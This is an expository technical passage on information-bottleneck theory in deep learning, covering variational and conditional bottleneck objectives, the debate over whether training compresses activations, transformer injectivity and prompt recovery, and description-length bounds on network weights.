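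"Deep Variational Information Bottleneck" tested a penalty on retained information, weighted by β, on ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The model was trained on features from an existing network. Accuracy was 80.12% with β = 0.01 and 78.75% for a deterministic version, compared with 80.4% for the original network. The rate, an upper bound on the mutual information I(z;x) between the representation z and the input x, fell from over 10,000 bits at β = 0 to about 45 bits. This bound can be far above the mutual information. A million equally likely pictures have an entropy of about 20 bits, so I(z;x) over the training set cannot exceed about 20 bits in either case.

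They also tested adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. An attack designed to make the networks classify photographs as soccer balls always succeeded against the deterministic networks, but with the bottleneck it succeeded on only 17 of 30 photographs. The other 13 were still misclassified, but not as soccer balls.

### Changing the noise or the reference distribution

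Achille and Soatto's Information Dropout multiplies each activation f(x) by a random factor ε, where ln ε is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation α(x). The network computes α separately for each input, so it can add more noise to the uninformative parts of an image. Ordinary dropout is the special case in which the factor is either zero or a constant.

When f(x) is positive, multiplying it by ε adds Gaussian noise to ln f(x). If the reference distribution r(z) is flat on a logarithmic scale, the penalty depends only on the width of the noise and equals −ln α(x) plus a constant. The constant is arbitrary because a flat distribution over an infinite range cannot sum to one. Minimising the penalty can still reduce the retained information, but its value does not measure that information in bits.

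Achille and Soatto tested whether the penalty removes nuisances. They pasted MNIST digits over photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and trained a network to classify the photographs. They trained a second network to identify the digit from the first network's representation. As β rose, the digit became harder to identify and classification of the photographs improved, consistent with the link between minimality and invariance. But the second network received activations with the noise left on, so the experiment does not show how much information a network retains if its noise is switched off after training.

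They also give a reason to choose an r(z) whose components are independent. With the best such r, the average penalty equals I(z;x) plus the total correlation of z, which is zero only when the components of z are independent. The loss then favours a z that has independent components as well as little information about x.

The conditional entropy bottleneck changes the reference distribution. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, penalises I(z;x|y), the information z carries about the input beyond what the label accounts for. Because y can affect z only through x,

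I(z;x|y) = I(z;x) − I(z;y).

For a sufficient z, this is the upper limit on nuisance information from the theorem of Achille and Soatto. In place of r(z), Fischer trains a distribution b(z|y) that depends on the label, and the loss becomes

average of −log q(y|z) + (1/γ) · average of log(p(z|x)/b(z|y)).

A larger γ means less compression. Suppose Gaussian noise of variance 1 is added to both activations of the shape-and-colour network, so that z₁ has mean ±2 and z₂ has mean ±3. With a standard Gaussian as r(z), the penalty is 4.5 nats for z₂ and 2 nats for z₁, although z₁ can carry at most 0.69 nats (1 bit) about shape. With b(z|y), the penalty for z₁ is zero because the label already predicts its mean, but the penalty for z₂ is still at least 1.15 nats if b is Gaussian, because the label does not predict the colour.

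The two exact objectives are equivalent when γ = 1/β − 1, so any difference in results comes from the bounds. On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, Fischer found that the conditional version was more accurate and more resistant to attack than the original variational version at every setting. At γ = 1, z carried about 2.3 nats of information about the image in both versions, just enough to specify one of ten classes. When Fischer replaced the labels with random ones, deterministic networks always memorised them, while networks with either bottleneck learned nothing in 100 epochs unless the penalty was very weak.

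On CIFAR-10, the best network with γ = 1 reached 97.51% accuracy, compared with 97.06% with a much weaker penalty. Fischer trained three networks at each setting and picked the best by test accuracy, so a difference of half a point is weak evidence that the stronger penalty improves accuracy.

### When the input determines the label

Most labelled datasets give each input one label, and Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that the objective behaves oddly in this case. The largest achievable I(z;y), plotted against I(z;x), rises in a straight line until both quantities equal H(y), and is flat from there on. This is because I(z;y) can exceed neither I(z;x) nor H(y), and both limits can be reached when x determines y. If z equals the correct label with probability α and is blank otherwise, then I(z;x) = I(z;y) = α·H(y), which gives every point on the rising line as α goes from 0 to 1.

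Minimising the objective means finding the highest line of slope β that touches the curve. For every β between 0 and 1, that line touches only the corner. At β = 1 every point on the rising part minimises the objective, and at β = 0 every point on the flat part does. Varying β therefore never traces out the trade-off between compression and prediction, which is why the results in the table above go straight from keeping the shape to keeping nothing. If the input almost determines the label, the solutions stay close to the corner.

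Their repair is to square the compression term:

max I(z;y) − β·I(z;x)².

On the rising part, with I(z;x) = r, the objective is r − βr², which has a single peak at r = 1/(2β). In the small network, the peak is at half a bit about shape when β = 1 and a quarter of a bit when β = 2.

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the standard and squared objectives on MNIST, using a noisy layer of two activations. The standard objective produced only three solutions, which retained about 8 nats about the input (no compression), 2.3 nats (the corner) and no information. The change to retaining no information came at β ≈ 0.45 rather than 1, probably because of imperfect optimisation. The squared objective also produced intermediate solutions, with ten clusters of digits at β = 0.05, six at 0.2 and three at 0.5.

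The intermediate solutions were not very meaningful. One three-cluster solution had a cluster for 1, a cluster for 7 and a cluster for the other eight digits, and other runs grouped the digits differently. Similarly, for animal photographs, a compressed representation z that is blank half the time can score as well on the objective as one that merges similar breeds of dog.

By the same reasoning, if a network with several layers makes no errors on a dataset, each layer must contain all H(y) bits of information about the label. Later layers can still contain less information about the input than earlier ones.

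Any β between 0 and 1 leads to the corner of the curve, which is convenient for someone who wants a minimal sufficient representation but a problem for anyone who wants to study or use the rest of the curve. Piran, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2020), in *The Dual Information Bottleneck*, assume some noise in the labels when the data has none. This can restore a smooth curve, but its shape then depends partly on the noise they chose.

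### Recent versions

A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-readable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Users can inspect and correct the concepts. A known weakness is leakage, in which the predicted concept values also carry other information about the image. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on I(x;c), the mutual information between the input x and the concept layer c.

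On a set of bird photographs, the penalty improved the accuracy of all seven model variants, by between 0.4 and 4.7 percentage points. In one common variant, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7% and a leakage score fell from 4.7 to 2.0. A classifier without concepts reached 91.9%, so most of the gap between it and the variant remained. The penalty also raised the variant's average accuracy as users corrected more and more concepts, from 54% to 66%.

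Results on a set of animal photographs were mixed, and some variants lost about a point of accuracy. There is also reason to doubt that compression explains the gains. Galliamov and colleagues tried six values of β with inconclusive results, and some of the ordinary models carried less information about the input than the penalised ones. They suggest that ordinary models discard useful information too and that the penalty helps to retain it, which would be a different mechanism from the one that motivates the bottleneck.

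Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, change what counts as complexity. Their objective favours synergy, meaning information that several input features provide only in combination. With N features, it is

max I(z;y) − (β/2N) Σ [I(x₋ᵢ;Q) + I(xᵢ;Q)],

where z is the network's output, xᵢ is one feature and x₋ᵢ is all the others. Q is a variable built from outputs and labels that gives more weight to pairs that occur together more often than chance, and for a perfect classifier it is simply the label. Take two fair bits as the input. If the label is their exclusive-or, neither bit alone says anything about it, and the penalty is zero. If the label copies one of the bits, the penalty is β/2. The standard bottleneck penalises both cases equally, by β, because the output carries one bit about the input in each.

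Westphal and colleagues compared image classifiers of different depths and found that those with more synergy tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy (r = −0.79). They measured synergy between the image and the random crops and flips applied in training, which is related to the sum in the objective but not the same. They also proved that the standard objective never exceeds the new one if training accuracy is perfect, but this does not mean that maximising one maximises the other.

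The experiments use the new quantity to monitor networks during training, not as a loss, so they do not show whether training on it would help. They also estimate information by sorting values into bins, which introduces errors. The complexity term involves only inputs, outputs and labels, so it does not measure how much information the hidden layers retain.

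## Whether ordinary training compresses the activations

Cross-entropy puts no penalty on I(x;z), so discarding surplus information does nothing to lower the loss. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that training discards it anyway. Their argument has three premises:

1. Training has two phases. I(z;y) rises during a short fitting phase, and then I(x;z) falls during a much longer compression phase.
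2. The compression comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.
3. The compression is largely responsible for generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs outside the training set.

If all three were true, ordinary training would produce approximately minimal sufficient representations without a bottleneck penalty.

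### The information plane

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted each layer as a point, with I(x;z) on the horizontal axis and I(z;y) on the vertical axis. Tishby and Zaslavsky had proposed this plot, called the information plane, two years earlier. Each layer's point moves across the plane during training. The data processing inequality implies that a deeper layer cannot lie above or to the right of an earlier one.

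The main network had seven hidden layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Each unit applied tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The input was 12 bits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere. All 4,096 possible inputs were equally likely, so H(x) was 12 bits. The label depended, with a little noise, on a property of the pattern that stays the same when the sphere rotates, and I(x;y) was about 0.99 bits. The inputs fall into 64 groups, each made up of patterns that are rotations of one another. A representation that identifies only the group is sufficient and needs at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so the network could discard at least 6 bits of information about the input without losing any about the label.

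Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with its bin, so that the mutual informations would be finite and could change during training. They then computed each layer's mutual information with the input and with the label from a complete table of the 4,096 inputs, for 50 networks with different starting weights and training samples. When the networks trained on 85% of the inputs, the layers gained information about the label for a few hundred epochs (passes through the training set), then slowly lost information about the input for thousands more. They ended close to the best trade-off that the information bottleneck allows.

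When the original experiments used only 5% of the inputs for training, the layers still lost information about the input, but they also lost information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed most of the overfitting in that case to the compression phase.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's evidence for the second premise was a change in the gradients after about 350 epochs. Before that point, the average gradient was much larger than its variation between batches. Afterwards the variation was larger, and the weights moved almost at random among settings with low training error. They argued that such a random walk maximises the entropy of the weights and thereby H(x|z), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the activations are known, but they deferred the rigorous analysis. On MNIST, estimating mutual information was too hard, so they measured only the gradients, which showed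 the same change.

### Saturation and bins

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the original code and saw the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and used 100 bins spaced evenly between the lowest and highest activations seen in training. The measured I(x;z) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, using an estimator based on a mixture of Gaussians instead of bins.

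A model with a single hidden unit explains the difference. Let x be Gaussian with variance 1, and let the unit compute h = tanh(w·x). Since x determines h, the information between x and the binned activation is just the entropy of the bin. With 30 bins, it comes to the following:

| Weight w | Where the activations fall | Binned information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A few bins around zero | 2.6 bits |
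| 1 | Almost evenly across all 30 bins | 4.9 bits |
| 100 | Mostly the two outermost bins | 1.2 bits |

Weights tend to grow during training, so the measured information first rises and then falls. The true I(x;h) is infinite for all three weights. With ReLU and bins of constant width, the measured information keeps rising, because half the inputs always land in the bin at zero while the other half spread over more bins as w grows.

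The measured compression disappears with smaller bins, even in tanh networks. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) repeated the original measurement with different bin sizes. As the bins shrank, the curves approached a constant 12 bits, the entropy of the input. This is the true value, because a tanh network almost always gives different inputs different activations. A ReLU network can merge inputs exactly, because it turns all negative numbers into zero, yet the measured compression appeared in tanh networks and not in ReLU networks.

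Saxe and colleagues also object that the network contains neither the bins nor any equivalent noise. Two networks can compute the same function and still get different scores. For example, suppose a hidden unit computes h = a·x and the output is h/a, which equals x for any nonzero a. If an observer adds noise of variance 1 to h before measuring, the information is 0.5 bits for a = 1 and 3.3 bits for a = 10.

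### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided this objection by building Gaussian noise into every hidden unit of the network, so that I(x;z) was finite and described the network as it actually ran. In networks trained on MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely changed the number of validation errors (about 51, compared with 50 without noise), but a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to about 2,200.

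Even with noise, the mutual information is hard to estimate because the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the size of the layer. In one case the theoretical requirement was 4 billion samples, but Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million after checking that larger samples did not change the estimate.

Their explanation of compression starts from a single noisy unit, tanh(w·x + b) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its four equally likely inputs are −3, −1 and 1, which share one label, and 3, which has the other. With w = 1 and b = 0, the four outputs are at least 0.23 apart, far more than the noise, so the unit carries 2 bits about the input. With w = 5 and b = −10, the first three outputs all lie within 0.0001 of −1, and the fourth lies near +1. The noise hides the small differences among the first three, so the unit carries only 0.81 bits, the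 entropy of the label. In this case I(x;z) falls because the outputs for inputs with the same label have moved close together.

Goldfeld and colleagues found that noisy networks sometimes compress, and that I(x;z) follows the degree of clustering whether or not they compress. Networks without noise also cluster inputs with the same label, and the binned measure tracks this clustering. The original plots therefore showed a real change in the distances between activations, while the mutual information stayed constant.

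The shape-and-colour network shows the same effect if training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The loss keeps w₁ large, but nothing stops w₂ from shrinking. Suppose each activation is rounded to the nearest whole number. With w₂ = 3, the rounded layer carries 2 bits, one for shape and one for colour. Once w₂ has fallen to 0.3, z₂ rounds to zero for either colour, and only the shape bit is left. But w₂ never reaches exactly zero, so the unrounded layer carries 2 bits at every step.

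### Replies and later measurements

Several later studies did find compression without tanh. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusts the estimator to the range of the activations as training proceeds. It reports that some ReLU networks compress and others do not, and that an average over 50 of them shows no distinct phases. In some networks, compression came before fitting. Networks using ELU, Swish or centred softplus, which also do not saturate on both sides, did compress, though less than tanh networks.

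Shwartz-Ziv reviews further cases, including a convolutional ReLU network that compressed on MNIST. In another study of ReLU networks on MNIST, compression appeared with weight decay but not with plain cross-entropy, as in the shape-and-colour network. But *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in any layer of standard convolutional networks, even with tanh.

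These results conflict less than they seem to, because each study chose its own resolution for telling two activations apart. For example, Swish compresses according to the adaptive estimator, but Westphal and colleagues tested five activation functions with ordinary binning and found compression only for tanh. Their synergy-based measure fell for all five, and they also report interpretable dynamics in larger networks, including a fine-tuned language model. However, that measure does not track what the hidden layers retain.

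So the first premise survives only in a weaker form: training often, though not always, pulls inputs with the same label together.

### Randomness and generalisation

A direct test gave evidence against the second premise. Saxe and colleagues trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the whole training set and so avoids the randomness of batches. The tanh networks compressed about as much as they had with random batches, so compression does not require that randomness. The change in the gradients also occurred in networks that did not compress, so it does not guarantee compression.

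To test the third premise, Saxe and colleagues studied deep linear networks, where one can calculate the mutual information exactly by assuming some noise. These networks did not compress, yet some generalised well. Saxe and colleagues also found networks that compress without generalising.

Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, extended such calculations to large nonlinear networks. Their formula, from statistical physics, assumes that the weight matrices of different layers behave like independent random matrices. To keep this roughly true during training, they wrote each matrix as a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and trained only the stretch. They concluded that the relationship between compression and generalisation "remains elusive". They used unusual networks and synthetic data, so their results are weak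 evidence about ordinary networks.

Invertible networks are a stronger counterexample. i-RevNet, an image classifier from 2018, consists of blocks that can each be undone exactly. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs b and a + F(b), where F is an ordinary trainable function. Given the output, one can compute F(b) from b and subtract it to recover a, even if F itself discards information. A stack of such blocks preserves the whole image up to the final stage, which pools the activations and turns them into class scores. i-RevNet still classifies photographs well. For this reason, *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) counts invertible architectures among the problems for the theory.

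i-RevNet proves that a classifier can generalise without losing any information in its hidden layers. It does not rule out a role for clustering, since an invertible map can still bring images of the same class close together. The version of the third premise about mutual information is therefore false, while a version about distances remains open.

Saxe and colleagues found one form of compression that does fit the intuition behind the theory. They trained networks on inputs with some relevant and some irrelevant components. The hidden layer's measured information about the irrelevant components fell even though its total information about the input rose, so a plot of total I(x;z) would not show this compression. It happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a later phase.

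### Language models keep every prompt distinct

Two recent results on language models seem to reopen the dispute. The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, first released in October 2025, implies that a standard transformer almost surely loses no information about its prompt. In a 2026 paper, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues describe the pretraining of such models as lossy compression.

Because the squared distance between two prompts' activations is a real-analytic function of the weights, the proof needs only one choice of weights that gives the prompts different activations. If the prompts differ in their last token, one can switch off the rest of the network so that the activations are just that token's embedding (its initial vector) plus a vector for its position. Different embeddings then give different activations. If the prompts first differ at an earlier position, one can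 set an attention head to copy the token from that position to the last one.

After any finite number of training steps, the probability that the weights lie exactly in the set where prompts collide is still zero, whatever batches the training used. A gradient step moves the weights from w to w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss and η is the step size. This map is also real-analytic, and its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map changes small volumes, is zero only on a set with no volume. Everywhere else, a step can stretch or bend a small region of weights but cannot flatten it to zero volume, so the probability stays zero after each step.

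The proof applies only to smooth activation functions such as GELU or tanh, not to ReLU, which has a corner at zero. Someone can also deliberately create a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding.

Besides comparing random prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues searched where collisions seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the results. They again found no collisions, in more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B.

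The recovery algorithm SIPIT can find a prompt's tokens from its activations one at a time, from left to right, because a transformer's activations at one position depend only on the tokens up to that position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, it tests at most T·V candidates. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to test first. On GPT-2 Small, this cut the average time to 28 seconds, from 3,890 seconds with a random order. SIPIT also tolerates errors in the observed activations, as long as they are no larger than half the smallest gap between the candidates' activations. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, it recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts while trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average.

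*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* confirms that the released code works on GPT-2, where it recovered 100 out of 100 prompts. However, SIPIT needs the activations at every position. According to the theorem, the last token's activations alone determine the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from them to future work.

### Pretraining as lossy compression

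Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, placed large language models on the information plane. Binning every unit separately would take too much memory, so they used a "soft entropy" estimator:

1. Scale each activation vector to length 1, which leaves only its direction.
2. Draw 100 random reference directions.
3. Measure the cosine between the activation and each reference direction, and use softmax to turn the 100 cosines into weights that sum to one.
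4. Average these weights over all tokens in a sample of text. Compute the entropy of the average, and divide by log 100 so that the maximum is 1.
5. Repeat the calculation for tokens that share a label, and subtract the average result from the entropy in step 4. The difference estimates the mutual information between activations and label.

The scores are averages over all layers. For I(x;z), the label is the current token or the last two, three or four tokens, and for I(z;y) it is an equally short run of the following tokens. The text came from C4, a large web crawl.

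OLMo2 is a family of open models with saved checkpoints from throughout pretraining. In the 7-billion-parameter model, I(z;y) rose first. As the loss levelled off, I(x;z) began a slow fall that lasted most of training. The 32-billion model followed a similar path. The 1-billion model completed the first phase, but then oscillated and moved slowly away from the supposed optimum. With three- or four-token labels, I(z;y) fell along with I(x;z) in the second phase, contrary to the 2017 theory.

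The pattern also depended on the training recipe. Pythia 6.9B, an older model trained on far less text, was still expanding its representations late in training, and Conklin and colleagues consider it undertrained. In OLMo2 7B, the two phases appeared on two other datasets and with 50 reference directions instead of 100.

The claim that compression is "optimal" is weaker than it sounds. The true information bottleneck curve required too much computation, so Conklin and colleagues compared models with the line I(x;z) = I(z;y), scoring each by the ratio I(z;y)/I(x;z). They acknowledge that the line is generally looser than the true curve. With short labels, the line is not even a strict limit, because the data processing inequality guarantees I(z;y) ≤ I(x;z) only if z depends on y through x alone. Here z depends on the whole preceding text, while x is only its last few tokens.

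Long labels also push the ratio towards 1 regardless of the network. If every four-token string occurred just once in the sample, each label would pick out a single activation vector. Step 5 would subtract the same average for x and y, and the ratio would be exactly 1. Conklin and colleagues report that longer labels bring models closer to the line, but they treat the four-token estimates as unreliable because so many strings are rare. This problem affects the single-token results least.

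They also compared 47 open models with their average scores on six benchmarks, using rank correlations.

| Quantity measured in the activations | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| I(x;z), single tokens | −0.38 |
| I(z;y), single tokens | 0.08 |
| Ratio I(z;y)/I(x;z), single tokens | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

The highest correlation, 0.76, is for the information that activations carry about whether human raters preferred or rejected a response, not for compression. Preferred responses in this dataset are often also more correct or more relevant, so the measure may partly reflect how well a model recognises a good answer. Closeness to the line has a lower correlation, 0.52, and it did not predict performance on the benchmark for following precise instructions (0.07). Neither correlation shows that compression causes good performance.

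### Why both results can hold

Nikolaou and colleagues ask whether two different prompts ever produce exactly the same activations. Conklin and colleagues measure how strongly the rough direction of an activation depends on a few neighbouring tokens. A prompt of 20 tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 contains about 312 bits, and injectivity means the activations preserve all of them. A distribution over 100 reference directions has an entropy of at most 6.6 bits. The largest single-token value of I(x;z) among the open models was 0.15 of that maximum, or about 1 bit.

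The soft-entropy score can therefore fall while every prompt stays distinct, just as rounding removed the colour from the shape-and-colour network while w₂ was still above zero. The estimator also doesn't use the length of the activation vector, although length alone could distinguish two prompts. The exact activations are "lossless" even though a coarse summary of them is "lossy".

Finite precision weakens the first result more than the collision tests suggest. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last token's activations at a given layer are 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so they can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or 17 bits per token, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activation vectors. Some of those prompts must therefore collide, and the model accepts far longer ones. But nearly all possible prompts of this length are gibberish.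 Real text is much more predictable, so the same counting argument does not show that ordinary documents must collide.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights, and the smallest distances between prompts were larger than at full precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* found collisions after rounding the activations themselves to 4 bits. These results are compatible because the activations in Nikolaou and colleagues' tests still had many possible values.

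Hu and colleagues extend the strict result to the model's output, showing that with exact arithmetic, a standard language model's next-token probabilities almost surely identify the entire prompt. Softmax can give the same probabilities for different logits, since adding a constant to every logit doesn't change them, but this almost never happens for two different prompts. The output probabilities are also a real-analytic function of the weights, so for any two given prompts, it is again enough to find one choice of weights that gives different probabilities. Hu and colleagues start from the earlier construction and choose the final linear map so that the two prompts have different most likely tokens, and the rest of the proof carries over.

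The full list of output probabilities therefore contains, in Shannon's sense, all the information about the prompt that is present in the activations. Some of that information can still be missing from a single sampled token, which carries at most 17 bits in Llama-3.1-8B, and a reader with limited precision or skill may be unable to recover it from the full list.

The extraction method also affects what a reader can recover. Hu and colleagues gave a model a prompt telling it to love a certain animal and had it generate 10,000 number sequences. They then searched for a prompt that would make the same model likely to produce those sequences. In 18 of 20 runs, the prompt they found named the right animal. Seven of the eight existing search methods they tried never found a prompt that did.

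## How much information the weights hold

Computing I(w;D) requires training on many possible datasets, but most questions about memorisation concern a single trained network. We can answer these using the network's description length. If the network predicts equally well after one of its weights is rounded to a single decimal place, the remaining digits are irrelevant to the task, and a description of the network can omit them.

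### The cost of sending a network

Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs of a training set. Only the sender has the correct outputs, which the receiver needs. The sender trains a network whose design they have agreed on, sends its weights, and then sends the corrections that turn the network's outputs into the correct ones. A more finely tuned network needs fewer corrections, but its weights take more bits to send. Under the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one with the smallest total number of bits for weights and corrections.

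The simplest scheme rounds every weight to a fine grid of spacing t. If the two parties have agreed on a distribution P for the weights, a weight w has a code length of −log t − log P(w). When P is a Gaussian centred on zero, this length grows with w², so minimising the total description length is the same as ordinary training with weight decay. Hinton and van Camp call the scheme wasteful because it encodes every weight to the same precision, even those that only need to be roughly right.

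Their alternative gives each weight a distribution Q, which is wide if the predictions tolerate noise in that weight and narrow if they don't. The transmission then goes as follows:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a precise value w from Q.
2. The sender transmits w with the code based on P, at a cost of −log t − log P(w).
3. The sender transmits the corrections for a network with that w.
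4. The receiver, who now has all the correct outputs, runs the same training algorithm and obtains the same Q.
5. From Q and w, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used. There were −log t − log Q(w) of them.

The random bits could have carried another message, so the sender can subtract them from the message length. This is the "bits back" argument. The spacing t cancels, and the average net description length of the weight is the average of log(Q(w)/P(w)), which is KL(Q‖P) and is zero when Q is identical to P.

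### A choice of code

Achille and colleagues base their definition on this cost. If L(w) is the training loss, summed over the examples in D, they minimise

average of L(w) over w drawn from Q + β·KL(Q‖P).

For a given P and β, the information in the weights is KL(Q‖P) at the minimum. A larger β penalizes KL(Q‖P) more heavily, so the best Q is wider and the information is smaller. At β = 1, the whole expression is the length of Hinton and van Camp's message.

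Bayesian statistics uses the same formula, with P as the prior and Q as an approximate posterior. Honkela and Valpola (2004) explain in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* that the formula can be interpreted either as a code length or as a measure of how badly Q approximates the true posterior. Achille and colleagues use only the code-length interpretation. Fixed weights leave no uncertainty for a posterior to describe. Q instead describes noise that the network could tolerate, whether or not anyone adds it, and need not match the spread of weights across repeated training runs. P is an agreed code that only has to be fixed before anyone sees D.

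The result therefore depends on the code, and its absolute size can be misleading. Listing the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 50,000 × ln 10 ≈ 115,000 nats. Achille and colleagues concede that encoding the millions of weights in a typical network takes far more, so nobody would use such a network to compress labels. They are more interested in how the length changes with β.

Two choices of code give familiar quantities. The first uses the average of Q over all the datasets that the source could produce, written Q̄. For any P, the same split as for the rate in the variational bottleneck gives

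average KL(Q‖P) = I(w;D) + KL(Q̄‖P).

The last term is zero only if P = Q̄. So Shannon's measure is the average description length under the best code, and any other code gives a longer average.

The second choice makes both distributions Gaussian. P has mean zero and standard deviation τ for every weight, while Q has its centre at the trained weights w\* and covariance Σ. Close to a minimum, the loss rises by about ½ δᵀHδ when the weights move by δ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. Noise with covariance Σ therefore adds ½ tr(HΣ) to the average loss. Minimising ½ tr(HΣ) + β·KL(Q‖P) gives

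Σ = β·(H + (β/τ²)·I)⁻¹,

and the information in k weights is

½ [log det(I + τ²H/β) + (‖w\*‖² + tr Σ)/τ² − k].

When a network predicts most training labels correctly, H is close to the Fisher information matrix F. F measures how sensitive the network's output distribution is to its weights, and a small weight change δ shifts that distribution by a KL divergence of about ½ δᵀFδ. F depends on the inputs and the network's own predictions, but not on the true labels.

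These formulas differ slightly from the published ones. The Taylor expansion in the appendix of Achille and colleagues' paper lacks the ½ in front of tr(HΣ), and this omission adds about 0.35 nats (½ ln 2) for every weight with substantial curvature. Their final formula also subtracts k where it should subtract k/2.

### The shape and colour weights

The shape-and-colour network is small enough to check this by hand. Suppose it trains on 1,000 examples, of which 50 have the wrong label. (If every label were correct, the loss would keep falling as w₁ grew, so there would be no minimum to expand around.) The probability of the correct shape is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w₁)), as before, and the loss is −950 ln p − 50 ln(1 − p). Its minimum is at p = 0.95, where w₁ = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. The curvature there is 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 47.5, and H and F are equal because the logit is linear in w₁.

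With β = 1 and τ = 10, the noise that w₁ tolerates has variance 1/(47.5 + 0.01) ≈ 0.021. Its information is

½ [ln 4,751 + (8.67 + 0.02)/100 − 1] ≈ ½ [8.466 + 0.087 − 1] ≈ 3.8 nats,

or 5.4 bits. The colour weight has no effect on the loss, so its best noise is as wide as P. If its value happens to be 1, the formula gives ½ [0 + (1 + 100)/100 − 1] = 0.005 nats, and even this remainder is only there because Q has its centre at 1 and not at 0.

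| | Shape weight | Colour weight |
|---|---|---|
| Value after training | 2.94 | 1 |
| Curvature of the loss | 47.5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of tolerated noise | 0.145 | 10 |
| Information | 3.8 nats | 0.005 nats |

The bits-back argument gives the same answer. Sending w₁ to a precision of one millionth takes about 17.1 nats on average, but the receiver recovers 13.3 of them, which leaves 3.8. Listing 1,000 binary labels directly takes 693 nats. Sending them using the network takes about 203, of which 3.8 are for the weights and 199 are for the corrections, including half a nat caused by the noise.

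The information in w₁ depends only weakly on the settings. Ten times as much data makes the curvature ten times larger and adds ½ ln 10 ≈ 1.2 nats, while raising β to 10 subtracts about as much.

Shannon's measure, I(w;D), is much smaller. Suppose the source flips each label independently with a probability of 5%. The best w₁ then varies between datasets with a standard deviation of about 0.145, the same as that of the tolerated noise. So Q̄ has twice the variance of Q, and I(w;D) is ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats. Most of the 3.8 nats come from locating w₁ within the broad range that P allows, and someone who knew the source would already know roughly where w₁ lies. If a coin toss decided which shape gets the label +1, as in the earlier version of this example, I(w;D) would rise by one bit, or 0.69 nats.

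### From description length to test error

A network with a short description cannot do much worse on new data than on its training set. Take a loss that lies between 0 and 1 for each example, such as the error rate, and fix P and a constant β > ½ before seeing N independent examples. The PAC-Bayes bound then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every Q satisfies

test loss ≤ 1/(1 − 1/(2β)) · [training loss + (β/N)·(KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ))].

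Both losses are averages over examples and over weights drawn from Q, so the guarantee applies to the network with noisy weights and only indirectly to the one with exact weights.

For the small network, the training error is 5% and the KL term is 3.8 nats. With β = 2.5 and δ = 5%, the bound on the test error is 8.4%. The true test error is 5%, the rate at which labels flip. A network that had memorised 1,000 random binary labels would need about 693 nats, and the bound would then exceed 1 and place no limit on the test error.

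Hinton and van Camp fit the mean and variance of P to the training data and ignore the few bits needed to send those two numbers. Omitting these bits hardly changes the description length, but fitting P to the data violates the PAC-Bayes bound's requirement that P be fixed in advance. Among choices of P that meet this requirement, P = Q̄ gives the tightest bound on average, and the average KL term is then I(w;D).

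### Random labels

Achille and Soatto use the information in the weights to explain overfitting. Let θ stand for the unknown distribution that generated the data, and let x and y be all the training inputs and labels. They split the expected training loss into four terms:

H(y|x,θ) + I(θ;y|x,w) + average KL − I(y;w|x,θ).

The first term is the error that would remain even if one knew θ, and the second is the information about θ that the labels contain but the weights do not. The KL term measures how inefficiently the network turns its weights into predictions. The last term is the information that the weights contain about these particular labels beyond what θ explains. This term is subtracted, so a network can lower its training loss by memorising labels. Achille and Soatto counter this by adding β·I(w;D) to the loss, using a computable upper bound in place of I(w;D).

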